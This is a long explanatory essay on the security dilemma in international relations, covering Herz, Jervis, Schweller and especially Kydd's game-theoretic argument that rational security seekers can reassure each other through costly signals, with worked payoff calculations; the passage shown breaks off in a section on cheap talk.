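# Whether fully rational security-seeking actors ever end up fighting each other

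## What does it mean to say that peaceful actors can end up fighting?

In international relations, the security dilemma is a situation in which steps one actor takes for its own safety make others less safe. The others respond with steps of their own, and everyone may end up more frightened and more heavily armed than before. Scholars have used the idea to explain arms races, the outbreak of the First World War, the Cold War and ethnic violence within states. It implies that actors who want only to be safe might still fight each other. Since the 1990s, scholars have argued over whether that can happen when the actors also reason without error.

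*Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2023) traces the underlying idea to Thucydides, who blamed the war between Athens and Sparta on the growth of Athenian power and the alarm this caused in Sparta. It also cites Thomas Hobbes, who in 1651 distinguished people who attack for gain from people who attack for safety. The modern literature keeps Hobbes's distinction. A security seeker prefers mutual peace to gaining at another's expense, while a greedy actor would exploit a cooperative partner even if it were itself safe. In *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997), the political scientist Charles Glaser prefers "greedy" to the more common "expansionist" and "aggressive" because those words don't distinguish greed from the other reason a state may seize territory, which is to feel safer.

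### Anarchy, fear and the spiral

The argument starts from anarchy, which in this literature means that no authority can enforce agreements or protect the parties. The political scientist John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" for what happens under these conditions. *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (Herz, 1950) describes groups that live side by side without belonging to any larger unit. Each must worry that another will attack or dominate it, so each gathers power. This makes the others less secure and pushes them to prepare for the worst, and the cycle repeats. Herz meant this to apply to individuals as well as states, and it can happen even if none of them wants conquest.

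In the same year, the British historian Herbert Butterfield reached a similar view by different reasoning. In *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict*, Butterfield (1950) wrote that people at war see only the enemy's sins, but that historians long afterwards often find two half-right parties, one too wilful and the other too proud, caught in a "terrible predicament". Booth and Wheeler (2008), in *Rethinking the Security Dilemma*, explain that Herz thought fear itself created a structure of conflict between groups, while Butterfield blamed people's inability to enter into the fear they arouse in others. Butterfield's explanation is harder to apply to fully rational actors, who would at least allow for the possibility that others fear them. He also assumed that his parties had some ordinary greed, so they are not pure security seekers.

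The political scientist Robert Jervis turned these ideas into a theory, first in his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* and then in a 1978 article. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* says the dilemma exists because many of the means by which a state makes itself more secure make other states less secure. Bars on a householder's windows alarm only burglars, but any navy large enough to keep Britain's shipping lanes open could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies. Before 1914 the foreign secretary, Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain nearer to Berlin. The Germans knew that their colonies and trade were at the mercy of the British fleet. Jervis called the British position half correct, since Germany did build its navy as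 an instrument against Britain.

A spiral can follow, in which each side's defensive steps raise the other's fear and hostility. Jervis traced one common kind of spiral to two linked mistakes. Leaders who know that their own arms are defensive assume that the other side knows it too. When the other side arms in reply, the leaders conclude that it can have no innocent reason to, and they arm further. In 1949 the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, told the Senate that the NATO treaty was aimed only at aggressors, and that any nation claiming to be its target should remember the proverb about the guilty who flee when nobody pursues them. By that reasoning, a Soviet objection to the treaty could only be evidence of guilt.

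Some spirals don't depend on a mistake of this kind. Van Evera's *Three Types of Spirals*, a set of MIT course notes from 2018, distinguishes spirals caused by blunders from those caused by tragic circumstances. Leaders blunder when they wrongly expect threats to make a rival compliant, or when they overlook a rival's interests, as American leaders did in 1950 when they failed to see that China considered it vital to keep American forces away from the Yalu river. In a tragic spiral, a state knows that its measures threaten others and expects a hostile reply, but sees no other way to be safe. Only a tragic spiral could occur between fully rational actors.

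Jervis contrasted the spiral model with the deterrence model. In the deterrence model, the danger is a greedy state that doubts whether its opponents will fight, so concessions encourage it and firmness restrains it. In the spiral model, the opponent is frightened, so firmness makes matters worse and the remedy is reassurance, which means acting in ways that convince the opponent that one is a security seeker. The First World War is usually used to illustrate the spiral model, and the Second World War to illustrate the deterrence model. Applying the wrong model can do great harm. Jervis thought that the British, partly because of their beliefs about 1914, mistook Hitler for an insecure defender of limited and legitimate claims, and chose a policy that would have suited that kind of Germany.

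### The stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, makes the difference between the two kinds of actor exact. An actor's type is its true preferences, which it knows and others do not. Trust is the probability an actor assigns to the other being a security seeker. A fully rational actor has consistent preferences, updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence) and chooses what gives the highest expected value. Those who use this definition know it is an idealisation. In his textbook *International Relations Theory*, the political scientist Andrew Kydd calls the assumption that states are rational "clearly false" as a description, though perhaps close enough in some contexts.

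Suppose two actors each choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating might mean keeping few arms, and defecting might mean building many. Yoder and Haynes (2020) use the payoffs below to set out the problem in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*.

| This actor | The other actor | Payoff to a security seeker | Payoff to a greedy actor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 2 | 1 |
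| Defects | Cooperates | 1 | 2 |
| Defects | Defects | 0 | 0 |
| Cooperates | Defects | −1 | −1 |

A greedy actor does better by defecting, whatever the other actor does. If the other cooperates, it gets 2 from defecting and 1 from cooperating. If the other defects, it gets 0 from defecting and −1 from cooperating. More information about the other would therefore not change its choice. Two greedy actors are in a prisoner's dilemma, where both defect and get 0, although each would have gotten 1 if both had cooperated.

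A security seeker does best by making the same choice as the other actor. Defecting against a defector gets it 0 instead of −1, and cooperating with a cooperator gets it 2 instead of 1. Two security seekers are therefore in a stag hunt, a game named after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, while any one of them can catch a hare alone. They all prefer stag, but a hunter who expects a companion to leave to chase a hare will do the same.

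Whether a security seeker cooperates depends on its trust, *t*, which is the probability it assigns to the other also being a security seeker. If the other will cooperate when it is a security seeker and defect when it is greedy, cooperating is worth 2*t* − (1 − *t*), or 3*t* − 1, and defecting is worth *t*. Cooperating is therefore better when *t* is above one half. Below that level, two security seekers defect against each other, and each gets 0 instead of the 2 it would have got if both had cooperated.

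The more an actor would lose by cooperating alone, the more trust it needs before it cooperates. If the lone cooperator lost 10 instead of 1, the necessary trust would rise above ten elevenths, or about 91 per cent. This calculation underlies one of Jervis's main claims, that the fear of exploitation drives the dilemma more strongly than anything else. An actor with ordinary suspicions may behave like a greedy one if misplaced trust would destroy it. After the Napoleonic Wars Britain, protected by the sea, could wait to see whether a continental power meant harm. Austria had strong neighbours on all sides and could not wait, so its chancellor, Metternich, claimed a right to supervise the internal politics of the Italian states.

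By the same arithmetic, whether a rational security seeker should defect depends on how far its trust is below 1 and how much it would lose if exploited. This is why a familiar argument for permanent suspicion fails. Booth and Wheeler quote the political scientist Barry Posen, who held that states must assume the worst "because the worst is possible", but that possibility implies only that trust is below 1.

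### What counts as fighting

The table gives mutual defection a payoff of 0 but doesn't define that outcome. Jervis took it to be an arms competition with a high risk of war, while Acemoglu and Wolitzky simply call it conflict. In arguments about the security dilemma, "fighting" can mean at least three things, and writers who seem to contradict each other are sometimes using different meanings.

Fighting can mean mistrust and arming. No one fires a shot, but both sides pay for weapons and give up what they could have gained by working together. Britain and Germany were fighting in this sense during their naval race, years before they went to war.

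"Fighting" can mean a crisis, a confrontation in which both sides think war may be close and have to decide quickly whether to strike, stand firm or back down. Each side's fear that the other will attack out of fear is strongest in a crisis. When Khrushchev offered to take Soviet missiles out of Cuba in 1962, he also assured Kennedy that the Soviet leaders understood they could not attack the United States successfully. Jervis reads this as an attempt to remove any American reason to strike first.

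Fighting can also mean war, which is harder to explain than an arms race. War destroys things that both sides value, so there should usually be some bargain that both would prefer to it. Glaser, citing work by the political scientist James Fearon, treats it as an open puzzle why states of either type do not compromise and avoid the losses of fighting. Showing that rational security seekers may arm against each other is therefore far from showing that they will go to war, and two actors who would never go to war might keep arming for decades. Jervis's claim about states that fail to understand the security dilemma is more about tension than about war. He thought it very likely that two such states, even if both are satisfied, will end up on worse terms than their situation requires, whether or not they ever go to war.

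### What the parties want and what they know

A second ambiguity lies in the word "peaceful". Three conditions are easy to run together.

One possible meaning is that no greedy actors exist. This describes everyone's preferences but not their beliefs, so a world could consist entirely of security seekers who all suspect one another. Full rationality alone does not rule this out, because Bayes' rule tells actors how to revise their beliefs but not which beliefs to start with. One could still ask where the suspicion came from if nobody had ever met a greedy actor.

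Another is that neither party to a particular relationship is greedy, but each may suspect the other of being so. Greedy actors may well exist elsewhere, so the suspicion can be reasonable. Suppose that 60 of every 100 actors are greedy, that everyone knows this, and that two actors meet at random and choose once whether to cooperate or defect. Trust is 0.4, below the threshold of one half, so everybody defects. In about 16 of every 100 meetings, both parties will be security seekers, and they will defect against each other even though neither has made a mistake. Most formal work on the security dilemma concerns this situation.

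The remaining condition is that both parties know that neither is greedy. Even with this complete trust, cooperation is not guaranteed. The stag hunt has a second stable outcome, in which each defects because it expects the other to. Acemoglu and Wolitzky include this outcome in their analysis as an inferior equilibrium. Yoder and Haynes, following Kydd, set it aside as unrealistic, arguing that actors who trust each other enough would be unlikely to settle on the worse outcome when the better one is available. That seems reasonable for two parties who can talk, but it requires an assumption about how they coordinate that does not follow from their being rational.

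The other difficulty concerns what the parties know about each other. Glaser points out that a state that wants only security might still choose war to become safer. Its neighbour may be certain that the state is not greedy and still have reason to fear it, because the state may be afraid of the neighbour. To feel safe, the neighbour must also know that the state does not fear it. Each side therefore has to know that the other seeks only security, and that the other knows the same about it. Even then, this knowledge covers only the present. Jervis observed that leaders cannot bind themselves or their successors, so a state that seeks only security today may have other aims in ten years.

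### Schweller's challenge

In "Neorealism's Status-Quo Bias: What Security Dilemma?" (1996), the political scientist Randall Schweller challenged structural realists, who derive the behaviour of states from anarchy itself. The best known of them, Kenneth Waltz, had written in 1979 that a state of war will exist even if all states seek only their own safety. Schweller argued that if all states are known to seek only security, they have no reason to fear each other. A neighbour's new tanks, for example, threaten no one if everyone knows that the neighbour wants only to keep what it has. If one state is greedy, the states that arm against it are responding to a real threat, and Schweller held that this is not a security dilemma either.

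Yoder and Haynes accept the first half of this argument. They cite Schweller for the point that fully informed security seekers could cooperate without risk of exploitation, and they attribute the security dilemma entirely to uncertainty. Glaser rejects the second half, arguing that a greedy state can also be insecure, and that arming against it may then make it act from fear as well as greed. But Shiping Tang later included the absence of greed on both sides in his definition of a security dilemma.

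If Schweller is right about known security seekers, the case for tragedy must rest on actors who are not greedy but cannot be sure of each other. How long two rational actors can remain unsure then matters a great deal, and Kydd argued in 1997 that they can usually resolve their uncertainty.

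## Why did Andrew Kydd argue that security seekers do not fight each other?

In 1997 Kydd published *Sheep in Sheep's Clothing* in the journal *Security Studies*, with the subtitle "Why Security Seekers Do Not Fight Each Other". The title turns round the proverb about the wolf in sheep's clothing. Many realists held that a state can never be sure that a peaceful neighbour isn't a wolf in disguise, so even a flock made up entirely of sheep would live in fear. Kydd answered that wolves find the disguise expensive and that sheep have many ways of showing what they are. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

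1. Two security seekers come into conflict only if each thinks that the other may be greedy.
2. A fully rational actor uses all the available evidence to judge whether another is greedy.
3. Security seekers have reason to supply evidence that greedy actors would find costly to imitate.
4. Therefore, if mistrust lasts, either one of the actors is greedy or someone's judgement is biased.

Schweller had already defended the first premise, and many later writers accepted it. Glaser pointed out that one fearful party can be enough, so the premise is slightly too strong as stated.

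The second premise conflicts with how structural realists usually describe states. Waltz's theory leaves out states' internal features, such as their form of government and ideology, to explain patterns that recur among states of every kind. A theorist may have good reasons to leave these features out, but a government trying to predict whether its neighbour will attack has no such reason to ignore them if they help.

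The third premise depends on the difference between cheap talk and costly signals. Cheap talk is a message that both security seekers and greedy actors can send without giving anything up. In 1907 Kaiser Wilhelm II told a reporter from the *Daily Telegraph* that Germany was building its navy against the Japanese. Any German ruler could have said this, whatever the fleet was for, and the interview only made relations with Britain worse. A costly signal is an action that a security seeker will take but that would require too great a sacrifice from a greedy actor. The two want different things, so leaving a neighbour's territory alone is a sacrifice only for an actor that would like to have it.

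A rational observer should become more suspicious of an actor that could easily have shown it was a security seeker but did not. This gives security seekers a further reason to show their motives.

### What security seekers can show

Kydd looked for evidence in four areas: a state's ideology, its treatment of minorities, its treatment of weaker neighbours and its military policy.

A government's ideology includes its beliefs about who ought to rule and whether other countries must eventually live under the same system. Other states have reason to worry about a government that believes it must convert or conquer other societies, and some reason to be reassured by one that accepts their right to live differently. A government's stated ideology is some evidence of its aims because the government also uses it at home, to recruit officials, teach children and justify its own rule. A greedy government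 that preached coexistence to reassure foreigners would be telling its own soldiers that the war it wanted was wrong, and might then find it harder to make them fight.

Observers can still disagree about what an ideology implies. In *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, Jervis (2001) describes one school of historians that believes ideology drove the Soviet Union to expand, and another that gives American ideology much of the blame. These historians disagreed even though they knew how the conflict had developed, which governments could not know at the time.

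A government usually has far more power over its minorities than over other states, so its treatment of them gives some idea of how it would treat foreigners who were equally unable to resist. A government with no wish to dominate anyone gives up little by leaving a minority its property, religion and language. A greedy government that wanted to look harmless would have to give up land, money or supremacy at home, perhaps for decades, before it gained anything from its neighbours' trust.

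This inference can go wrong in both directions. Liberal colonial powers tolerated dissent at home while conquering people overseas. A government that wants no foreign territory may persecute a minority because it expects that minority to side with an enemy. A rational observer would therefore treat a government's record at home as evidence of its intentions abroad, but not as proof.

How a strong state treats its weaker neighbours helps reveal its motives to other states. It could often take territory from them at little risk. A greedy state that pretends to want only security must forgo these gains for as long as it keeps up the pretence. Other strong states can learn from this restraint without putting themselves in danger.

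However, a state may put pressure on weak neighbours to feel safe. In 1957 Khrushchev privately told the Communist Party's Central Committee that earlier Soviet policy had driven Turkey and Iran into the arms of the United States and Britain. Jervis points out that Khrushchev never addressed whether the Soviet Union needed a sphere of influence along its southern border for security or wanted one for other reasons. If Khrushchev left this unclear when speaking to colleagues, foreign governments could hardly have inferred it with confidence from Soviet behaviour.

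Military policy bears most directly on whether a state can attack. A greedy state that gives up offensive forces loses the means to get what it wants, while a security seeker loses only whatever safety those forces provided. In *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997), an article on arms races from the same year, Kydd notes that a greedy state would willingly make a concession with no military value, so such a concession reveals nothing about its motives. A very large concession would be convincing but might leave a security seeker too vulnerable. Useful concessions carry a moderate risk and may be hard to find. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that states can safely reveal their motives in this way only if offensive and defensive forces are distinguishable and neither attack nor defence has the advantage.

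Montgomery's objection makes the rest of Kydd's list more important. A state doesn't usually weaken its defences by tolerating a religious minority or adopting an ideology of coexistence. If military restraint were the only evidence of its motives, a security seeker might often have to choose between staying safe and proving them. Other evidence may let it build some trust before it has to take a military risk.

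Open democratic politics makes all this evidence easier to read. Legislators debate the military budget, newspapers report on the government's plans, and opposition politicians gain by exposing what ministers want to hide. A democratic government that secretly wanted conquest would have to deceive its own public as well as its neighbours. When Britain's governing Liberals argued over naval spending in 1909, Germans could learn a lot from the British press about who wanted more battleships and why, while the British had less chance of learning what the kaiser's circle intended.

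The argument is therefore strongest for two democracies, and it offers one explanation of why democracies so rarely fight each other. It is weaker for two closed states that want only security. Even if they have acted accordingly, each has trouble showing the other its motives and record. Openness has a drawback too, since foreigners who follow a democracy's press will also read about politicians who want war.

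### Does Kydd mean never, or rarely?

Kydd's argument supports only the claim that rational security seekers will usually recognise each other and so will rarely end up in serious conflict, which is weaker than his categorical subtitle. Costly signals can raise trust close to 1 without reaching it, and whether that is enough depends on what an actor would lose if its trust were misplaced. The observer must also be able to see the signals before a crisis forces a decision.

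Kydd's later work fits this weaker reading. Kydd's publication list (2025) includes four articles from 2000 and 2001 on mistrust, arms control, reassurance and NATO enlargement, subjects that would need little study if security seekers recognised each other automatically. In a 2005 book, *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, Kydd accepted that a tragic spiral can occur without any error of reasoning, but argued that most spirals are probably not tragic.

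Jervis was more doubtful about how much states' actions reveal about their motives. The same hostile act can come from the hope of gain or the fear of loss. Jervis argued that if behaviour alone could reveal the motive, states would presumably recognise when they were in a security dilemma and try to deal with it. This is a good reason to doubt that any single act reveals much, but a weaker objection to Kydd's claim about a state's whole record, which includes how the state behaves when it has little to fear.

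Even a full record can leave the motive unclear, because a state may pursue one aim for the sake of another. Jervis gives the example of the Soviet missiles in Cuba. Recent scholarship suggested that Khrushchev wanted them partly to put pressure on the Western position in West Berlin, which makes the motive look offensive. But his aims in Berlin probably included keeping nuclear weapons out of West German hands and propping up the East German government, both of which look defensive. An American who correctly identified the immediate aim could still have misjudged the Soviet Union's type.

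Scholars have continued to debate how well states can read each other's intentions. Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2015), in *Correspondence*, argued about this with the political scientist Sebastian Rosato, who had published "The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers". One difficulty is that a state's intentions may change. Kydd's evidence helps somewhat, because ideologies and political institutions usually outlast individual leaders, but it can't show for certain what a state will want after a revolution.

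In *Ontological Security in World Politics*, Mitzen (2006) explains lasting conflict differently, suggesting that states may become attached to it. People need a stable sense of who they are, which Mitzen calls ontological security, and they maintain it through routines with others. Mitzen extends this to states. Two rivals may prefer a dangerous but familiar relationship to not knowing who they would be without it. Mitzen illustrates the theory with the Cold War and the conflict between Israelis and Palestinians after the Oslo accords, but states explicitly that these cases are not tests of it.

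Mitzen argues that rational security seekers could become attached to conflict through routine, which seems to contradict Kydd. But the two use different standards of rationality. In Mitzen's account, actors who follow a routine don't weigh their options or update their beliefs on new information, while someone who updates by Bayes' rule would do both. By Kydd's standard, then, this attachment would be a bias, which the conclusion of *Sheep in Sheep's Clothing* already allows as an explanation for conflict. This answer protects Kydd's argument, but it means that "fully rational" excludes anyone who follows a routine in Mitzen's sense.

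### Why a buildup can still cause rational fear

Kydd's arms-race article, *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*, can seem to refute *Sheep in Sheep's Clothing*. It shows that a military buildup can rationally make other states more afraid, even if nobody is psychologically biased. Glaser similarly wrote in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* that the security dilemma gives the spiral model a rational foundation. If that's right, a spiral of fear is not by itself a sign that someone has reasoned badly.

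In Kydd's model, each of two states knows whether it is greedy but not whether the other is. Each gathers private intelligence about the other, which is more often right than wrong. As a result, some security seekers start out trusting and others fearful, and neither state knows how fearful the other is. They then choose whether to build weapons, and may later attack. In one stable outcome, greedy states and fearful security seekers build weapons, while trusting security seekers don't. An observer who sees new weapons therefore can't tell whether the state that built them is greedy or afraid.

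Suppose, for illustration, that 70 of 100 possible neighbours are security seekers and 30 are greedy. Half of the security seekers are fearful, so 35 of them build, as do all 30 greedy states. An observer that sees its neighbour build knows that the neighbour is one of these 65. Its trust that the neighbour is a security seeker therefore falls from 70 per cent to 35 out of 65, or about 54 per cent. The observer has made no mistake, even though the neighbour may have wanted only to be safe.

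Bias would make the fall in trust much larger. Jervis had described leaders who assume that others know their own intentions are peaceful. An observer who assumed this would think that no security seeker had reason to fear it, and would conclude that any neighbour that built up its arms was greedy. The observer's trust would then fall from 70 per cent to zero. An unbiased observer would also become more suspicious after a buildup, but would still think its neighbour might be afraid.

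The same example shows why Kydd could be optimistic about rational actors in general. The 35 security seekers that held back have revealed their type, so observers now trust them completely. Across all 70 security seekers, average trust has risen from 70 per cent to about 77 per cent. This doesn't depend on the particular numbers. If an observer correctly understands how often each type takes each action, updating by Bayes' rule may lower its trust in a particular security seeker, but it never lowers average trust across true security seekers, and informative evidence raises that average.

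Despite that average, the neighbours of the 35 security seekers that built weapons now give them only a 54 per cent chance of being peaceful. The non-military evidence from *Sheep in Sheep's Clothing* can raise that estimate. Suppose that a tolerant ideology, good treatment of minorities and good treatment of weaker neighbours are each twice as common among security seekers as among greedy states. Any one of these signs would bring trust back to 70 per cent, and all three would bring it to about 90 per cent. That is more than enough for an actor that needs to be only 50 per cent confident before it cooperates, but slightly too little for one that would lose 10 by cooperating alone and so needs about 91 per cent.

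The calculation also assumes that the three signs are independent. If a state treats both its minorities and its neighbours well because of its liberal ideology, an observer who has already accounted for the ideology learns less from that treatment, and the three signs together may be little better evidence than one.

So the two articles are compatible. A buildup can rationally raise fear at one moment, while a longer and broader record usually lets security seekers recover. Kydd's arms-race model also includes a way out of the spiral, because a trusting security seeker that refrains from building reveals its type and can make the other side less afraid. A state in the model holds back partly because of what its restraint will reveal. Its cooperation doesn't depend on the threat of later punishment, unlike cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

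Under some conditions, fearful security seekers can also hold back from building new weapons. Kydd found that weak states, and states for which arms races and war would be very costly, are especially likely to do this to show that they are not greedy. The finding is surprising for weak states, which might be expected to be the most reluctant to go without new weapons.

Kydd's model also distinguishes arms races from wars. He notes that security seekers risk war with each other only if striking first brings some advantage. Without that advantage, a security seeker that expects an attack gains nothing by attacking first. It is therefore easier to defend the claim that security seekers avoid war with each other than the claim that they avoid arming against each other.

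### What would security seekers fight about?

James Fearon's work drew attention to structural causes of war that can affect even rational states. One is the commitment problem, in which two sides fail to agree because one cannot bind itself to keep the bargain later. This can happen even when neither side doubts the other's motives. It does not necessarily undermine Kydd's conclusion, because the two sides must still have something to disagree about, and that may have little to do with safety.

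Suppose a declining state expects a rising neighbour to demand a disputed province in ten years. The neighbour can't make a binding promise to leave the province alone, so the declining state may decide to fight while it is still strong. Anarchy is part of the explanation, since no authority can enforce the promise. But the promise matters only because both states want the province. If neither wanted anything the other had, a shift in power would give them much less to fight about.

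In other cases the search for security itself creates the conflict. In one such case, which Jervis calls a "deep" security dilemma, both sides would give up the chance to expand in exchange for safety, but no available arrangement would make both feel safe at once. In the simplest version, each feels secure only if its army is larger than the other's. Since they can't both have the larger army, they could know everything about each other's motives and still compete.

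## How can a security seeker prove that it is one?

Kydd's argument depends on a signal that security seekers would send but greedy actors would not. *Sheep in Sheep's Clothing* gave examples, but examples don't show that such a signal always exists. If two actors are very mistrustful, every convincing gesture might also be too dangerous to make. Kydd took up this problem with a formal theory of reassurance in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), and returned to it in chapter 7 of *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*. His answer is that the actors should begin with a gesture small enough to risk but large enough to be convincing.

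### A game in two rounds

In Kydd's reassurance game, the actors play twice, and each sees the other's first move before choosing its second. The second-round payoffs are those in the earlier table. With those payoffs, a security seeker that plays only once cooperates if its trust, *t*, is at least one half. The first-round payoffs are the same numbers multiplied by *a*, the stake. If *a* is 0.2, the first round matters a fifth as much as the second. Kydd's example is a trade treaty followed by a security treaty.

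A security seeker can prove that it is one in a separating equilibrium, a stable outcome in which different types act differently and so reveal themselves. In the first round, security seekers cooperate and greedy actors defect. If both actors cooperate, each learns that the other is a security seeker, and they cooperate again in the second round. Otherwise, both defect in the second round. This outcome is stable only if greedy actors don't want to copy security seekers, and security seekers are willing to risk cooperating in the first round.

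Cooperating in the first round lowers a greedy actor's payoff by exactly *a*, whatever the other does. It gets *a* instead of 2*a* against a cooperator, and −*a* instead of 0 against a defector. But with probability *t* the other is a security seeker, which will then cooperate in the second round, and the greedy actor can cheat it for a payoff of 2. The expected gain from this bluff is 2*t*, so a greedy actor has no reason to try it if *a* is at least 2*t*.

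Cooperating in the first round affects a security seeker differently. It gains *a* if the other is also a security seeker, because it gets 2*a* instead of *a*, and loses *a* if the other is greedy. On average it loses (1 − *t*)*a* − *ta*, or (1 − 2*t*)*a*, in the first round. But cooperating also gives it a probability *t* of finding another security seeker and getting 2 instead of 0 in the second round. The risk is worth taking if (1 − 2*t*)*a* is no more than 2*t*. This holds for any stake when trust is at least one half, and otherwise when *a* is at most 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*).

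So for *t* below one half, first-round cooperation separates the types when

2*t* ≤ *a* ≤ 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*).

If trust is one third, the stake must be between two thirds and 2. A stake of 1 works and makes the two rounds equally important. A security seeker then expects two thirds from cooperating in the first round and one third from defecting, while a greedy actor expects the reverse. Two security seekers with this much trust would defect and get nothing if they played only once, but over the two rounds each gets 4.

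Yoder and Haynes's intuition is that security seekers and greedy actors lose equally when someone exploits them, because both value their safety. But only a greedy actor gains from exploiting others, and it gives up that gain when it cooperates with a cooperator. So there should be some stake at which the security seeker will risk cooperating and the greedy actor won't.

### How narrow is the range?

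The upper limit is always above the lower one, because dividing 2*t* by a positive number less than 1 makes it larger. This is Kydd's central result. In the 2005 book, Kydd wrote that security seekers can cooperate "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". But the limits move very close together as trust falls.

| Trust | Lowest stake that works | Highest stake that works | Highest divided by lowest |
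| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.40 | 0.80 | 4.00 | 5 |
| 1/3 | 0.67 | 2.00 | 3 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.0200 | 0.0204 | 1.02 |

The two types lose different amounts in the first round only when they meet a cooperator. When nearly everyone they might meet is greedy, this difference hardly matters. At a trust of 0.01, a greedy actor loses *a* in the first round and a security seeker loses 0.98*a*, and both hope for a prize of the same size.

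The security seeker also gains less from trying as trust falls. Even at the lowest stake that works, where its gain is largest, cooperating beats defecting by only 4*t*², which is about 0.44 when trust is one third, 0.04 when it is 0.1 and 0.0004 when it is 0.01. Almost any drawback that the model leaves out, such as a week of bad press, could stop a very mistrustful government from making the gesture.

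All of this assumes that the actors know *t*. The formula also gives the range of trust over which a given stake works. A stake of 1 works for any trust between 0.25 and 0.5, a fairly wide range, but a stake of 0.22 works only between about 0.09 and 0.11. Two governments that each put the chance of the other being greedy at 90 per cent would therefore have to be right to within about a percentage point. They would also have to agree on how much the first issue mattered compared with the second. A government is unlikely to know either number so precisely.

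To judge whether another actor's cooperation is credible, a security seeker must know both how much it trusts that actor and how much that actor trusts it. The more a greedy actor trusts its partner, the more it expects to gain from a bluff. A cooperative first move is therefore weaker evidence of security seeking when the actor making it has more trust in its partner.

Yoder and Haynes note that Kydd's main conclusions still hold when the two sides start with different levels of trust. Choosing the stake gets harder, though. If trust is 0.1 on one side and 0.3 on the other, no single stake works for both, and the first step has to matter more to the more trusting side.

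Kydd therefore shows that a safe signal exists, but leaves open whether anyone could find it. This partly supports Montgomery's doubts about such signals without contradicting Kydd's mathematics.

### What happens at other stakes

Outside the separating range, Yoder and Haynes describe three other equilibria, leaving aside the one in which everyone defects only because everyone expects it.

When trust, *t*, is at least one half and the stake is below 2*t*, everyone cooperates in the first round. This is a pooling equilibrium, a stable outcome in which all types act alike, so their actions don't reveal which type they are. With trust of 0.6 and a stake of 1, a greedy actor bluffs by cooperating at first, giving up 1 for a 60 per cent chance of winning 2 later. Security seekers know this but still cooperate in the second round, because 60 per cent trust was already enough, and their partner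 betrays them 40 per cent of the time.

Oddly, a cooperative first move can reveal less about an actor when trust is higher. With the stake fixed at 1, it proves that the actor is a security seeker if trust is 0.4 but proves nothing if trust is 0.6.

When both trust and the stake are low, greedy actors bluff some of the time by cooperating in the first round. Suppose trust is one third and the stake is below two thirds. If no greedy actors bluffed, everyone would believe a cooperative first move, so a greedy actor would gain by bluffing. If all of them bluffed, or even just more than half, trust after a cooperative first move would still be below one half. No security seeker would then cooperate in the second round, and the bluffers would be worse off for having bluffed. A cooperative first move is therefore only partial evidence that an actor is a security seeker, and security seekers respond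 by cooperating in the second round only some of the time.

When trust is low and the stake is too high, everyone defects in both rounds. With trust of one third, this happens at stakes above 2. Security seekers would like to show what they are, but they could only do so by cooperating in the first round, and the risk of that outweighs the possible gain.

Actors that are unsure of the right stake should probably guess low. If the stake is too small, security seekers still make the gesture and observers learn a little from it, whereas if it is too large, nobody makes the gesture and observers learn nothing. The drawback of guessing too low is that a successful bluffer can cheat later, when the stakes are larger.

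### What if betrayal pays more than peace?

Kydd stated this result without conditions in 2005, but his earlier article said that reassurance is possible if trustworthy actors are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. The payoffs above satisfy that condition. In the second round, a security seeker that has found a partner gets 2 from cooperating, and a greedy actor that has fooled a partner gets 2 from cheating. The possible gain is the same for both, but the security seeker gives up less in the first round, so it is more willing to take the risk.

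A small change to the payoffs removes the guarantee. If a greedy actor gets 3 instead of 2 for exploiting a cooperator, and nothing else changes, the lowest stake that deters bluffing rises to 3*t*/(1 + *t*), while the highest stake a security seeker will accept stays the same. At a trust of 0.1, greedy actors now bluff at any stake below about 0.27 and security seekers refuse any stake above 0.25, so no stake separates the types. The same is true whenever trust is below one eighth.

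Equal losses from exploitation are therefore not quite enough to guarantee that a suitable stake exists. The greedy actor's reward for winning trust, relative to the security seeker's, also matters. Between two trading partners, a cheat's largest possible gain may well be less than the value of a lasting relationship. Between states, the gain could be much greater than that value if a surprise attack would remove a rival for good.

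### Do more rounds help?

More rounds help if they break the large later decision into smaller ones. Suppose ten rounds, each worth a tenth as much, replace the second round, and a security seeker stops cooperating as soon as the other actor defects. Two security seekers that have recognised each other still get 2 in all. A greedy actor that has won someone's trust can abuse it only once. Its best plan is to cooperate nine times, for 0.1 each, and defect in the last round for 0.2, which gives it 1.1 instead of the 2 it would get by defecting in the single large round.

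The lowest stake that deters bluffing therefore falls from 2*t* to 1.1*t*, while the upper limit stays the same. At a trust of 0.1, the usable range grows from 0.20–0.25 to 0.11–0.25. At a trust of 0.01, it runs from 0.011 to 0.0204. The highest usable stake is then almost twice the lowest, so actors no longer need to know their trust to within a few per cent of its value. Dividing the later stakes also fixes the problem in the example where exploitation was worth 3, because the bluffer's total prize is then only 1.2.

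This argument supports gradual reassurance better than the two-round game does by itself, but only if the stakes can be divided. States can reduce tariffs or missile numbers in ten steps, but they can't divide the decision whether to launch a first strike, and a state that has lost a war because of one betrayal may get no chance to stop cooperating.

The actors must also see each other's moves correctly. Acemoglu and Wolitzky conclude that in longer interactions, public misperceptions lead to eventual cooperation, while private ones lead to conflict traps. If both sides know that one of them misread an event, they can allow for the mistake. If only one side saw a violation, the other may not know why that side stopped cooperating, and may take the change as evidence of greed.

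### Words, promises and payments

The game also shows why a security seeker can't prove its type just by announcing it. An announcement is like a first round with a stake of zero. A greedy actor bluffs at any stake below 2*t*, so it will say whatever a security seeker would say as long as it has any chance of finding someone to fool.

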